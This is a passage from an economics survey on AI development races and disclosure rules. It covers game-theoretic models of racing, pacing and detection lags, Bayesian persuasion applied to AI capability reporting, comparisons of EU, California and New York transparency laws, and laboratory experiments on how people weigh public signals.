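If one firm stops first and its rival races until it finds out, the firm that stopped gets a payoff between 0.91 and 3.33. If the rival takes two years on average to find out, the payoff is 1.67, the same as from endless racing. With a longer lag, neither firm gains by stopping first, so endless racing, which makes disaster certain, is an equilibrium. Stopping together is also an equilibrium, but the firms may not reach it.

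With a constant hazard, the critical average lag is

$$\frac{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}{r\alpha}$$

where $\lambda$ is the hazard, $\alpha$ the growth in profit from a firm's own progress, $\beta$ the loss from its rival's, and $r$ the discount rate. A more dangerous technology allows a longer lag because it makes endless racing less attractive. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the formula with a hazard of 1 and a discount rate of 0.1, which give a critical lag of 15 years if the unit of time is a year.

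When the lag is shorter than this, every equilibrium of the constant-hazard model ends with both firms stopping. Each firm would still rather stop second, because the one that continues gets ahead before it learns that its rival has stopped. But that advantage lasts only as long as the lag, while every extra month of racing exposes both firms to the risk of disaster. Once detection is fast enough, the firms overshoot on average by an amount at most roughly proportional to the lag.

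### When a rival might never stop

The argument so far depends on each firm knowing that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival might be "crazy", meaning it will race whatever happens. *Trust* is the probability that the rival is rational.

Rational firms can then coordinate in two ways. They can stop together at a date they both expect, without proof that the other has stopped. Or one can stop first, hoping that a rational rival will follow once it finds out. Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, since a rational rival responds sooner. But it makes stopping together harder to sustain, because a firm loses little by racing on until it can confirm that the other has stopped.

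When detection is fairly slow, stopping together requires less trust than stopping first, which creates three zones:

- With low trust, too little for either kind of coordination, every equilibrium is an endless race.
- With intermediate trust, enough to stop together but not to stop first, rational firms may stop at once or race for ever.
- With high trust, enough to stop first, endless racing between rational firms becomes unlikely. To find the upper limit on its probability, divide the odds of rationality needed to stop first by the actual odds, then square the result.

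In the next table, the hazard and profits are the same as in the previous example, and each firm is 80 per cent sure that the other is rational.

| Average detection lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 79% | No level is enough | Stop at once, or race for ever |
| 20 months | 81% | 89% | Race for ever |
| 12 months | 86% | 66% | Race for ever with a chance of at most 23% |
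| 3 months | 95% | 40% | Race for ever with a chance of at most 3% |

When rivals see each other's progress after a 24-month delay, waiting for confirmation harms a firm just enough that both keep to a joint stop. With a 20-month delay, the harm is too small to sustain the joint stop, and neither firm is yet willing to stop first. With a 12-month delay, a rational rival would respond soon enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

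Intermediate detection lags can do severe damage. There is a 64 per cent chance that both firms are rational, and disaster is certain if either is not. Cutting the lag from 24 to 20 months can therefore raise the chance of disaster from 36 to 100 per cent. In this example, a rule that speeds up detection slightly could be worse than no rule, while one that speeds it up a lot would be better.

The reversal matters less in the paper's own illustration, where the hazard is twice the growth in profit and the reversal occurs at a trust of about 8 per cent. Joint stopping fails when the average lag drops below 2.3 years, and coordination returns only when the lag drops below about 0.56 years. But with so little trust, both firms are rational in fewer than one race in a hundred, so disaster is almost certain at any lag. Transparency is most likely to backfire seriously when the hazard only slightly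 exceeds the gain from racing, because the critical level of trust is then much higher.

### Firms that can slow down and resume

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that the danger ends when both firms stop. If existing technology stayed dangerous, a severe but steady hazard would not stop the race, because a firm would face that hazard whether or not it kept racing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let the danger persist but add safety research that can catch up with it. They also let firms slow down, pause and resume.

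Each firm now chooses any speed between 0 and 1. A *safety threshold*, the level of capability that people know how to handle safely, rises at a fixed speed $g$ below 1. Both firms risk disaster only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and the risk continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

*Racing* means advancing at full speed forever. When firms are level with each other at the threshold, *pacing* means advancing only as fast as safety does. Under the same strategy, a firm that is behind advances at full speed to catch up, and the leader may wait for it, unless safety is so far behind that the leader prefers to keep racing.

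The hazard may rise as capabilities move further ahead of safety. The *effective hazard* is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the actual hazard does. It equals $1/R-(r-\alpha+\beta)$, where $R$ is the value of racing per unit of current profit.

Two cutoffs determine what happens. The first is $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the amount by which each firm's profit grows faster if both firms race instead of pacing. When the effective hazard is below this cutoff, racing together is worth more than pacing together. Either firm can secure at least the racing payoff by speeding up alone, since its rival can at most keep level with it, so permanent pacing cannot last.

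If only one firm speeds up, its profit grows faster by $(1-g)\alpha$, which is the second cutoff. When the effective hazard is above this cutoff, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, though pacing still is. Between the two cutoffs, both are equilibria.

Take $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $r = 3$ and $g = 1/2$. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so a constant hazard of 0.9 lies between them. Pacing is worth $1/(3-0.5) = 0.4$ to each firm and racing is worth $1/2.9 = 0.345$. Both firms prefer pacing, but a firm may not be able to bring it about alone. In one of the paper's examples with this effective hazard, a firm with a small lead gets 0.345 if it races from the start, but 0.340 if it first slows down until its rival catches up.

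Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If $g$ were 0.6, the cutoffs would be 0.4 and 0.8, and a hazard of 0.9 would rule out endless racing. Greater patience also favours pacing when the hazard rises with distance from safety, because patient firms give more weight to danger later in the race.

### The longest lag that pacing can survive

These results assume that each firm always sees the other's capabilities. But AI developers often have unreleased internal models, so Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new capability affects profit and risk, and becomes visible to the rival, only after a fixed lag $L$. Firms pace until they see a departure from pacing, then race forever.

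How long can the lag be before one of them would rather cheat? Consider the same example with a constant hazard of 0.9, and measure values from the moment when the first models built after the decision to cheat come into use. For a time $L$, the cheat's rival still has models built at the slower pace. The cheat's profit grows at $\alpha-\beta g = 1.5$, while discounting and the hazard reduce its value at $3+0.9 = 3.9$, a net decline of 2.4. When the rival's faster models arrive, the cheat's profit grows at only $\alpha-\beta = 1$ and the net decline becomes 2.9. Cheating is therefore worth

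$$\int_0^L e^{-2.4t}\,dt+\frac{e^{-2.4L}}{2.9} = \frac{1}{2.4}-e^{-2.4L}\left(\frac{1}{2.4}-\frac{1}{2.9}\right)$$

This is 0.345 if the rival responds at once and 0.417 if it never does. Pacing is worth 0.4, so it survives as long as

$$L \le \frac{\ln 4.31}{2.4} \approx 0.61$$

With a lag of 0.61, the cheat builds a lead of 0.30 before its rival responds, and the rival can never catch up. This lead makes the cheat's profit 36 per cent higher than if the two were level, just enough to offset the danger.

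The same calculation for other hazards gives:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Transparency matters only in the middle of this range. When the hazard is low, firms race even if they can see all of each other's progress, and when it is high, pacing is an equilibrium even if progress stays secret for a long time. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing internal progress before release, for instance by hosting evaluators from an outside AI-testing organisation such as METR. A shorter lag makes pacing possible in more cases but does not guarantee it, because joint racing is also a Nash equilibrium whatever the lag.

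### Contests where news discourages laggards

Economists who study research contests have more often found reasons to hide progress. The contests they study carry no shared danger, so the organiser wants as much effort as possible. Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir (2019), in *Designing Dynamic Contests*, study contestants who don't know whether a project is feasible. A rival's partial success encourages them because it is evidence that the project is feasible, but laggards also learn that they are behind and may work less. The organiser therefore has to choose when to release news of progress, and can use intermediate prizes to release it.

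*Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) shows that the best disclosure rule depends on how the organiser divides the prize. If the first to succeed gets the whole prize, the organiser should announce success at once. But hiding successes until the end and splitting the prize equally among everyone who succeeded can produce more innovation.

When contestants know that any success would be public, they infer from silence that their rivals have not succeeded, which makes the project seem less feasible. Suppose a project is feasible with probability one half and, if it is, each of two researchers would independently succeed with probability one half. A researcher who has failed, and knows nothing about her rival's results, thinks the project has a one-in-three chance of being feasible. If she learns that her rival failed too, her estimate falls to one in five, and she may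 give up. Hiding results keeps her from learning of her rival's failure, and sharing the prize lets her still win something if her rival has already succeeded.

News that makes a laggard give up can be harmful in a vaccine contest, where the organiser wants a breakthrough. In a race to build a dangerous technology such as AI, the same news may benefit the public if the laggard's exit slows the race or makes the leader more careful.

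### Why a firm may conceal a breakthrough

A firm may not want to reveal its progress even if both firms would benefit from a more open race. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, model two firms that can develop a product with an old method or first look for a faster one. Suppose the old method takes 4.5 years on average, while the new one takes 2 years to discover and 1 more to use. At first, both firms look for the new method.

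If North finds the new method and South knows, South should stop searching and use the old method. This gives South an 18 per cent chance of finishing first, compared with 17 per cent if it keeps searching. If North keeps the discovery secret, South keeps searching, so secrecy slightly improves North's chance of winning.

North could instead patent the method and license it to South. But South will pay less for a licence once it knows enough to choose its best alternative. Concealment is also safer for North if the law lets it keep using the method after South patents it. Kim and Poggi find that firms conceal when this protection is strong enough and the prize is large enough. In the example, if protection is certain, immediate patenting and licensing stops being an equilibrium when the prize exceeds about 9.6 times the expected cost of developing with the old method. Full concealment may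 require an even larger prize.

Sharing would bring the product to market in 1.5 years on average, compared with 1.83 under concealment. Kim and Poggi count the delay as a loss, although it might not be one if the product is dangerous. Their result also suggests that AI developers with the most at stake may be the least willing to report a breakthrough after they have made it, so a commitment to report progress has to come before the breakthrough.

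### When the laggard is the danger

Disclosure that helps a laggard catch up can make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that learn about a technology over time and see each other's progress. Each can deploy now, at some risk of a disaster that harms both, or wait until it understands the technology better.

In one of the draft's examples, a laggard that deploys the best version it can build has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Once it has caught up, it can deploy an equally powerful version with only a 1 per cent risk. If the laggard is hostile to the leader and has a reasonable chance of winning with its inferior version, it deploys that version immediately despite the risk. In that case, the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up.

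If enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance of winning, the laggard waits, and the race becomes more dangerous when the capability gap closes. In the static models, close races were the dangerous ones because neither team could wait and learn. Stafford and colleagues warn that openness could also make laggards capable enough to gamble when they would otherwise be too weak to try.

### Conduct and ability

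The case for transparency is stronger in Fudenberg and Koh's models than in the static ones because it reveals conduct, and a firm that expects its rival to respond to its conduct has a reason to hold back. In the static models, transparency reveals a fixed ability. A team that learns its rival is close can respond only by cutting its own safety, and the rival cannot become less capable to reassure it. Similarly, in the lake example, news about the buyer gave Eva and Finn a reason to overfish, while prompt news about each other's catches helped to prevent it.

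But these models omit the harm that the static ones describe. The firms know each other's starting positions and top speeds, so there is no hidden ability to reveal. A real report on a new AI model would reveal both how capable its developer is and how fast it has been moving, so it could do both harm and good. The models also assume that the news is never wrong. If false alarms were possible, strategies that punish any departure from a set pace with endless racing would sometimes start a race between two firms that had both kept to that pace.

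### What nobody has measured

Fudenberg and Koh choose their numbers to illustrate the theory and don't estimate them from data. Nobody has measured the hazard or how it changes with capability, and no disaster of this kind has happened from which to estimate it. Nobody has measured the speed of safety research in the same units as capabilities either, though $g$ affects both cutoffs. Trust is equally hard to measure because it depends on what each firm believes a rival would do in a situation neither has faced.

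Researchers have a better chance of estimating the other parameters. Revenue data might show how a firm's profit responds to its own new models and to its rivals', although prices, marketing and computing costs change at the same time. Release dates and internal records could show how long developers keep capabilities hidden.

Without such estimates, we cannot convert the longest lag, 0.61, into months. If one unit of time is a year, the lag is about seven months, but $r = 3$ then means that firms value a dollar of profit next year at only 5 cents today. If $r = 3$ instead corresponds to a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, one unit is 30 years and the lag is about 18 years.

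## Information design: choosing what an AI disclosure rule reveals

The static race models compare three cases, in which developers know no one's capabilities, only their own, or everyone's. A legislature has more options, since it can make developers report a test score or only whether the score passes a threshold, to the public or only to an official, and before or after a model's release. *Information design* is the theory of choosing among such rules. A designer commits to an information structure in advance, and people then choose how to act on what they learn.

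### The prosecutor and the judge

The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. The prosecutor and judge both think the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the full results.

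If he investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he settles the question beyond doubt, she convicts 30 per cent of the time. He does better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants:

| The investigation points to | Guilty | Innocent | The judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 30 | 30 | Convicts |
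| Innocence | 0 | 40 | Acquits |

She convicts 60 of them, although she knows 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. (The example assumes that she convicts when the odds are even.) She is right in 70 of the 100 cases, as often as if she had acquitted everyone, so the information is worth nothing to her.

Like the fruit grower's, the judge's possible beliefs after the report must average out to her prior, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit on what the prosecutor can make her believe. The designer can therefore find the best rule from a graph of his payoff against the other person's belief. If a rule leads to one of two beliefs, his average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line between those two points on the graph. The most he can get from any rule is the height, at the prior, of the graph's *concave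 closure*, the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below the graph. The prosecutor's graph is 0 for beliefs below one half and 1 from there on. The line from the graph's starting point, at a belief of 0, to the top of the step has a height of 0.6 at the prior of 0.3, so 0.6 is the most he can get. Silence is best when the graph is concave, and full disclosure is best when it is convex.

The adviser who got the fruit grower to pick her crop on 62.5 per cent of evenings had solved the same problem.

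### Advising several people at once

The judge decides alone. With several players, a designer may also withhold information for their own good.

Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, extend the theory to several players. The designer can simply recommend an action to each of them, as long as the rule is *obedient*, meaning that nobody who knows the rule would gain by ignoring his recommendation. If the players have no information of their own, this requires, for every player $i$, recommended action $a_i$ and alternative $a_i'$,

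$$\sum_{\theta,\,a_{-i}} \psi(\theta)\,\sigma(a_i,a_{-i}\mid\theta)\,\big[u_i(a_i,a_{-i},\theta)-u_i(a_i',a_{-i},\theta)\big] \ge 0$$

where $\psi$ is the prior, $\sigma$ the rule, $a_{-i}$ the others' actions and $u_i$ the player's payoff. These conditions are linear in the rule's probabilities, so a computer can find the best rule by linear programming.

In their example, a government wants as much investment as possible. A firm that invests gains 0.55 in a good state and loses 1 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. Without advice, the firm doesn't invest. The government's best rule is to recommend investment in every good state and in 55 per cent of bad ones.

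With two firms, the best rule depends on how each firm's investment affects the other. If each gains an extra 0.05 when both invest, the government should give them the same public advice, which can get both to invest in 63 per cent of bad states. If each instead loses 0.05 when both invest, private messages work better. In each bad state the government tells exactly one firm to invest, and that firm cannot tell whether the state is good or whether it is bad and the other firm has been told to stay out. Each firm then invests in 50 per cent of bad states, compared with 48 per cent under the best public announcement.

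The public announcement's weakness is that it has a second equilibrium, in which both firms ignore the advice. At 63 per cent, a firm gains by following the advice only if it expects the other firm to follow it too. Mathevet, Perego and Taneva (2020), in *On Information Design in Games*, find the best rule for a designer who assumes that the players will reach the equilibrium that is worst for the designer. They describe the problem in terms of what players believe about the state and about each other's beliefs.

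### Grading banks

Bank regulators already face this kind of choice. They test whether each bank could survive a severe shock, then decide how much of the result to publish.

In *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018), each bank owns an asset. The regulator can forecast part of the asset's value, and the rest is luck. A bank loses a valuable project if its cash ends up below 1. A bank can insure itself by selling the asset to investors for its expected value, but it will sell only for at least 1, since a lower price would guarantee the shortfall.

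Suppose that three equally common kinds of bank have forecast values of 1.4, 0.8 and 0.6, and that luck adds or subtracts up to 0.5, with every amount equally likely. Only the regulator knows which kind each bank is.

| What the regulator publishes | Banks that sell | Share of banks that fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 57% |
| Every forecast | The strong | 53% |
| The best pass-or-fail grade | The strong, the middling and half of the weak | 15% |

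If the regulator publishes nothing, investors pay only the average value of 0.93, and no bank sells. Under the best rule, the banks that pass are worth exactly 1 on average. Each strong bank's surplus of 0.4 covers a middling bank's deficit of 0.2 and half of a weak bank's deficit of 0.4. The strong banks accept this because they also want insurance.

In better times the regulator should disclose nothing. If the values were 1.4, 0.9 and 0.7, the average would be 1, so every bank could sell and none would fall short. Publishing every forecast would leave 47 per cent of banks short, another example of the Hirshleifer effect.

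The rule has to change if banks know their own strength. A strong bank that keeps its asset has only a 10 per cent chance of losing its project, which is worth 1, so it won't sell the asset for less than 1.3. Its surplus shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1, and the regulator's best rule leaves 49 per cent of banks short.

Goldstein and Leitner also find that in some cases the best rule gives a weaker bank a better price than a stronger one, so a bank might throw away assets to get the better price. If stronger banks must do at least as well as weaker ones and the regulator cannot randomise, the best rule grades banks in order of strength. For some values, that rule is full disclosure.

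### A disclosure game between two developers

The next game applies the same method to AI. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Two developers are either close in capability or far apart, and neither knows which. Each chooses to be careful or to rush, and each gets 3 if both are careful. Rushing adds 1 to a developer's own payoff if the two are close, because the developer may win the race, and subtracts 1 if they are far apart. It always lowers the rival's payoff by 4.

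| | Close | Far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one rushes | 4 for it, −1 for its rival | 2 for it, −1 for its rival |
| Both rush | 0 each | −2 each |

Regardless of what its rival does, a developer gains by rushing exactly when it thinks "close" is more likely than not. A regulator knows the truth and wants to maximize the developers' payoffs.

Suppose the prior chance of "close" is 0.3. If the regulator says nothing, both developers are careful and get 3. If it always tells them the truth, both rush in the close cases, and their average payoff falls to 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.

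Now suppose the prior is 0.7. Silence makes both developers rush every time, for an average of 0.3 × −2 = −0.6. Telling the truth raises this to 0.9, because they are careful when they are far apart. The regulator can do better still with an alert that it issues in four out of seven close cases and never when the developers are far apart. Out of 100 races:

| The regulator | Close | Far apart | Both developers |
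|---|---|---|---|
| Issues an alert | 40 | 0 | Rush |
| Issues no alert | 30 | 30 | Are careful |

Developers that see no alert think the odds are even, which is just enough to keep them careful. Overall, developers rush 40 per cent of the time, so the average payoff is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

No rule can do better than this one. A developer is careful only if at least half of the cases that produce the message it gets are far apart rather than close. Only 30 cases in 100 are far apart, so both developers can be careful in at most 60. In the other 40 they rush and get at most 0, which they get if all 40 are close. Private messages would not help, because neither developer's best choice depends on the other's.

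For priors above one half, the best partial rule is always worth twice as much as full disclosure:

| Prior chance of "close" | Silence | Full disclosure | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 2.1 | 3 (silence) |
| 0.6 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The ranking would reverse if rushing lowered the rival's payoff by less than 1. Two close developers would then both gain by rushing together, and full disclosure would be best at any prior.

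The regulator can use a fixed threshold instead of tossing coins. Suppose the gap between the developers has ten equally likely sizes and the seven smallest count as close. If the regulator issues an alert only for the four smallest gaps, the table is the same. The alert's threshold is therefore stricter than the point at which developers begin to gain by rushing, so some mildly close races trigger no alert.

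### What the developers already think

The best rule leaves developers on the edge of rushing when there is no alert, so a small error about their prior can make it fail. If their prior is 0.75 instead of 0.7, they still put the chance of "close" at 56 per cent after no alert, and they rush whether or not there is an alert. A cautious regulator would issue alerts in 70 per cent of close cases. This lowers the average payoff from 1.8 to 1.53, but it works as long as the developers' prior is below about 0.77.

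The regulator can also achieve less when the developers have evidence of their own. Suppose both developers and the regulator see the same signal about the gap, which is right 80 per cent of the time. With a prior of 0.7, the best rule is worth only 1.5. Full disclosure is still worth 0.9, but silence is now worth 1.02, because the developers are careful whenever the signal suggests that they are far apart. A regulator that could choose only between silence and full disclosure would now choose silence.

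Leaks move the expected payoffs towards those under full disclosure. If the truth reaches both developers one time in five, the best rule's value falls from 1.8 to 1.62 at a prior of 0.7, and the value of silence falls from 3 to 2.82 at a prior of 0.3. Silence also gives each developer a reason to spy. At a prior of 0.3, a developer that secretly learned the truth would expect a payoff of 3.3 and leave its rival with 1.8. If both spied, each would get 2.1.

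### Who learns what, and when

A real regime has to choose the recipients, the content and the timing of each report.

If a report goes only to the regulator, rivals know no more than they would with no disclosure. In the game, keeping rivals uninformed gives the best outcome at a prior of 0.3 and the worst at 0.7. The regulator can also act on the report, for instance by ordering better security, but the game does not include this.

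Exact capability scores reveal the size of the gap to rivals, while news that a model has crossed a threshold can work like the alert. Reports on safety practice concern conduct instead, and in the dynamic race models, prompt news of a rival's conduct can support restraint. An incident report may reveal a danger that other developers share, such as a flaw in a common technique, and its usefulness doesn't depend on who is ahead.

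A capability report published before a product's release reaches rivals while they can still cut their precautions. If they have already finished their safety work, the report can't make them cut it, much as a weather forecast did no harm once Cara and Dan had signed their agreement. After release, rivals can test the product themselves, so an official report adds less to what they know about its capabilities. News of incidents and changes in conduct, however, loses value with delay.

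The European Union, California and New York have made these choices differently. The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which closely follows the California law, will take effect on 1 January 2027.

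| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Summary of training data; list of models with systemic risk | Safety framework; report at each release, with a summary of risk assessments from large developers | Safety framework and release reports, much as in California |
| Regulator | Technical documentation; notice that a model has passed, or will pass, a computing threshold | Summaries of the risks of using models internally, normally every three months | Incident reports to an office in the Department of Financial Services |
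| Deadline for serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

In the EU, most of the detail on capabilities goes to the regulator, whose officials must keep it confidential. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also send a full safety report to the Commission's AI Office, and they publish a summary only if doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks. California's rules reveal more to rivals, though developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

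California exempts the summaries on internal use from its public-records law, which keeps news of unreleased models from rivals. Incident reports are also exempt, but from 2027 the state's emergency office must publish anonymous, combined figures on them each year. These figures are a garbling, in Blackwell's sense, of the information the office holds.

California's developers also design part of the signal. They choose the capability thresholds in their frameworks and the tests behind their reports, but the law forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Their position is like that of the prosecutor, who also chose his investigation and had to report its results honestly. None of the three laws bases its thresholds on how rivals would respond to the news.

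### Keeping to the rule

The regulator in the game would be tempted to break its own rule by withholding the alert in a close race, because both developers would then stay careful. If the developers expect this, they learn nothing from the absence of an alert, and at a prior of 0.7 they always rush.

Goldstein and Leitner discuss the same temptation to pass a bank that should fail. They argue that when there are very many banks, a regulator that has learned each bank's strength has no reason to change its grading rule, because the rule that was best on average is still best for the group as a whole. An AI regulator may face only one race between a few developers, and nobody could check from a single race whether the regulator issues alerts in four out of seven close cases.

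One remedy is to limit the test instead of distorting its result. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that letting the designer withhold results doesn't change the outcome if people know which test he ran and can verify whatever he shows them. They point to clinical trials, whose sponsors must register the design before enrolling patients. An AI regulator could likewise register an evaluation that detects four in seven close races and raises no false alarms. But the regulator would then also know less when deciding whether a model was safe.

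A threshold rule requires less trust in the regulator than a randomized one. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) describes a result by Titova and Zhang on senders who can prove the truth and whose preferences don't depend on it. Such a sender can do as well without commitment as with it exactly when some best rule involves no randomness and the sender would not gain by revealing everything. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) also examines when withholding proof can match the payoff from commitment. In the version of the game with ten gaps, the regulator could prove that the gap was one of the six largest without saying which. It could not produce that proof in a race that called for an alert, because the claim would be false.

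Developers must also trust the regulator's aims. Suppose the prior probability of a close race is 0.3 and a ministry wants rapid progress more than safety. Out of 100 races, it could issue alerts in all 30 close ones and in slightly fewer than 30 of the 70 others. Both developers would then rush almost 60 per cent of the time, the same figure as in the prosecutor example, and their average payoff would drop from 3 to about 0.6. Developers that suspected this motive would discount the alerts.

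Well-meaning regulators can undo each other's work. If two regulators each follow the best rule at a prior of 0.7 but draw their alerts independently, developers see at least one alert in 57 of 100 races instead of 40, and the average payoff falls from 1.8 to 1.29. A common threshold would avoid this loss. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) reviews work on competition between senders and reports no simple general rule. It cites one paper in which the effect of competition depends on what information the senders can provide, and another in which opposed senders can end up disclosing everything.

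### When developers speak for themselves

Developers can also disclose more than the law requires. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) explain the unravelling that left Hana unable to hide her weather forecast.

Suppose five developers have safety records worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to customers, and each can prove its own record at no cost. If all stay silent, customers pay each the average of 3, so the developers with records of 4 and 5 reveal them. The average of the rest is then 2, so the developer with 3 reveals its record. That lowers the average to 1.5, so the developer with 2 does the same, and customers correctly infer that the last developer's record is worth 1. The process can stop early if proof is expensive.

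Unravelling can raise payoffs in the disclosure game. At a prior of 0.7 with no official rule, both developers rush, so a developer that can prove they are far apart will do so, raising its payoff from −2 to 3. Its rival can then infer from silence that they are close, and the average payoff rises from −0.6 to 0.9.

But voluntary disclosure can also ruin a better rule. Investors and customers reward high scores, and if both developers publish their exact scores to impress them, the alert no longer conceals anything and the payoff falls from 1.8 to 0.9. Goldstein and Leitner note that strong banks would similarly want to identify themselves even when it is better for society to group them with weaker ones. None of the three AI laws stops a developer from advertising how capable its model is.

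Informed parties do not always end up revealing everything when disclosure is voluntary. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies parties who gain nothing from full disclosure, such as a supplier whose customer would use the facts to drive a harder bargain. It finds that voluntary disclosure can then lead to almost exactly the payoffs that a designer could achieve by choosing what is revealed. In some equilibria, though, the informed party does worse than if it had no way to prove anything.

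### Developers who shape their own results

The discussion so far has assumed that test results are reported honestly. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, the sender secretly chooses which tests to run and which results to show.

A test result is less informative if the developer can repeat the test in secret and show only the best result. Suppose a test always returns "far apart" when the developers are far apart, and does so 20 per cent of the time when they are close. A rival who initially puts the chance of "close" at 70 per cent will lower it to 32 per cent after seeing "far apart" from a single run, and stay careful. If the developer can run the test three times and show only the best result, it will have a "far apart" result to show 49 per cent of the time when the race is close. A rival who suspects this will put the chance of "close" at 53 per cent after seeing "far apart",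 and rush anyway. Requiring developers to register each run would restore the test's value.

A developer that knows a test in advance may also train a model to do well, or badly, on it. Leitner and Williams study this problem for banks in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. Banks game the test if the regulator reveals the model behind it, but if the model is secret, they may avoid socially beneficial investments for fear of failing. An easier test can solve the second problem, but revealing part of the model may still be best, for instance when capital shortfalls do little damage. A secret AI evaluation could similarly lead cautious developers to withhold useful features.

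### Disclosure on conditions

Developers could also reveal their capabilities to each other on agreed terms, without a regulator. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), DiGiovanni and Clifton study players who can make both their actions and their disclosures depend on other players' commitments. A developer could, for example, commit to share its test results only with a rival that has committed to stay careful whatever the results are. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, such commitments can lead to efficient outcomes without a mediator.

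In the disclosure game, this would give each developer a payoff of 3 at any prior, more than the best alert gives. But each developer would have to bind itself and check that the other has done so. DiGiovanni and Clifton have in mind computer programs that can inspect each other's code, and companies are much harder to inspect. If developers could bind themselves to be careful, they would not need to exchange information in this game. Conditional disclosure would matter more if the terms of their agreement depended on what each developer could do.

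### How little of this theory concerns AI disclosure

Very little published work applies information design to what rival AI developers learn about each other's capabilities. The race models compare a few fixed information structures and don't search for the best one.

Research that combines persuasion theory with AI mostly addresses other questions, and none of the three works discussed here models two developers deciding how careful to be after reading a report about each other. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) mentions a proposal to use persuasion theory in AI governance by steering AI systems through the information they receive. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies disclosure theory to what an AI system shows its user. Tian's *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) is closer to regulation because it models a principal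 who monitors an AI agent and decides how to use the evidence. Better monitoring gives the principal more options, but disclosing all the evidence is not necessarily best.

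## Laboratory experiments

In Morris and Shin's model, Gwen's best estimate of inflation was 3 per cent, but she published 2.4 to stay close to forecasters who leaned towards the official figure. Experiments suggest that real people also shift towards public information, but less than the model predicts.

### How people treat a shared signal

Cornand and Heinemann (2013), in *Measuring agents' reaction to private and public information in games*, put students in Gwen's position. Their 2010 draft of the same title describes 18 sessions in Strasbourg with 16 students each. They later added sessions with a stronger motive to match. In each round the computer paired students at random and drew a hidden number between 50 and 450. Both students in a pair saw the same public signal, and each also saw a private one. Every signal was within 10 of the hidden number. Each student then named a number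 and earned more the closer it was to the hidden number and to the partner's number. As in the forecasters' model, $r$ is the weight on matching.

Cornand and Heinemann (2015), in *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information*, compare the students' average weights with the theory. Expressed as weights on the public signal, the figures are:

| Weight on matching ($r$) | Equilibrium | Level-2 reasoning | Students |
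|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

(When only matching counts, any rule that both students follow is an equilibrium. The last row gives the limit as $r$ approaches 1.)

The students gave the public signal more weight as matching became more important, but less than they would have in equilibrium. *Level-2 reasoning* fits their choices better. A level-2 player realises that her partner has seen the public signal too, but assumes that he averages his two signals. If Gwen reasoned this way, she would publish 2.6 instead of 2.4.

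The students had little to gain by thinking further. When $r$ was 0.75, a student whose partner used the average weight could have gained only about 2 points per round, out of a possible 400, by switching to her best reply. Professional forecasters with careers at stake might try harder. Still, the students played up to 30 rounds with the same payoffs, and Cornand and Heinemann saw no sign of learning except when $r$ was 1.

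In that case, private information lowered the students' earnings. Two students who both named the public signal would have matched perfectly and earned 100 points each. But on average, students gave their private signals a weight of about 0.24, although using these signals could only move their choices apart. If everyone had used that weight, each student would have lost about 4 points per round.

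### Does the harm from public signals survive?

Cornand and Heinemann prove that the harm in Morris and Shin's model disappears if nobody reasons beyond level 2, because a more precise public signal then always improves accuracy. With $r$ at 0.75 and private signals of precision 1, the expected losses are:

| Precision of the official estimate | Loss in equilibrium | Loss with level-2 reasoning |
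|---|---|---|
| 0 (no estimate) | 1 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
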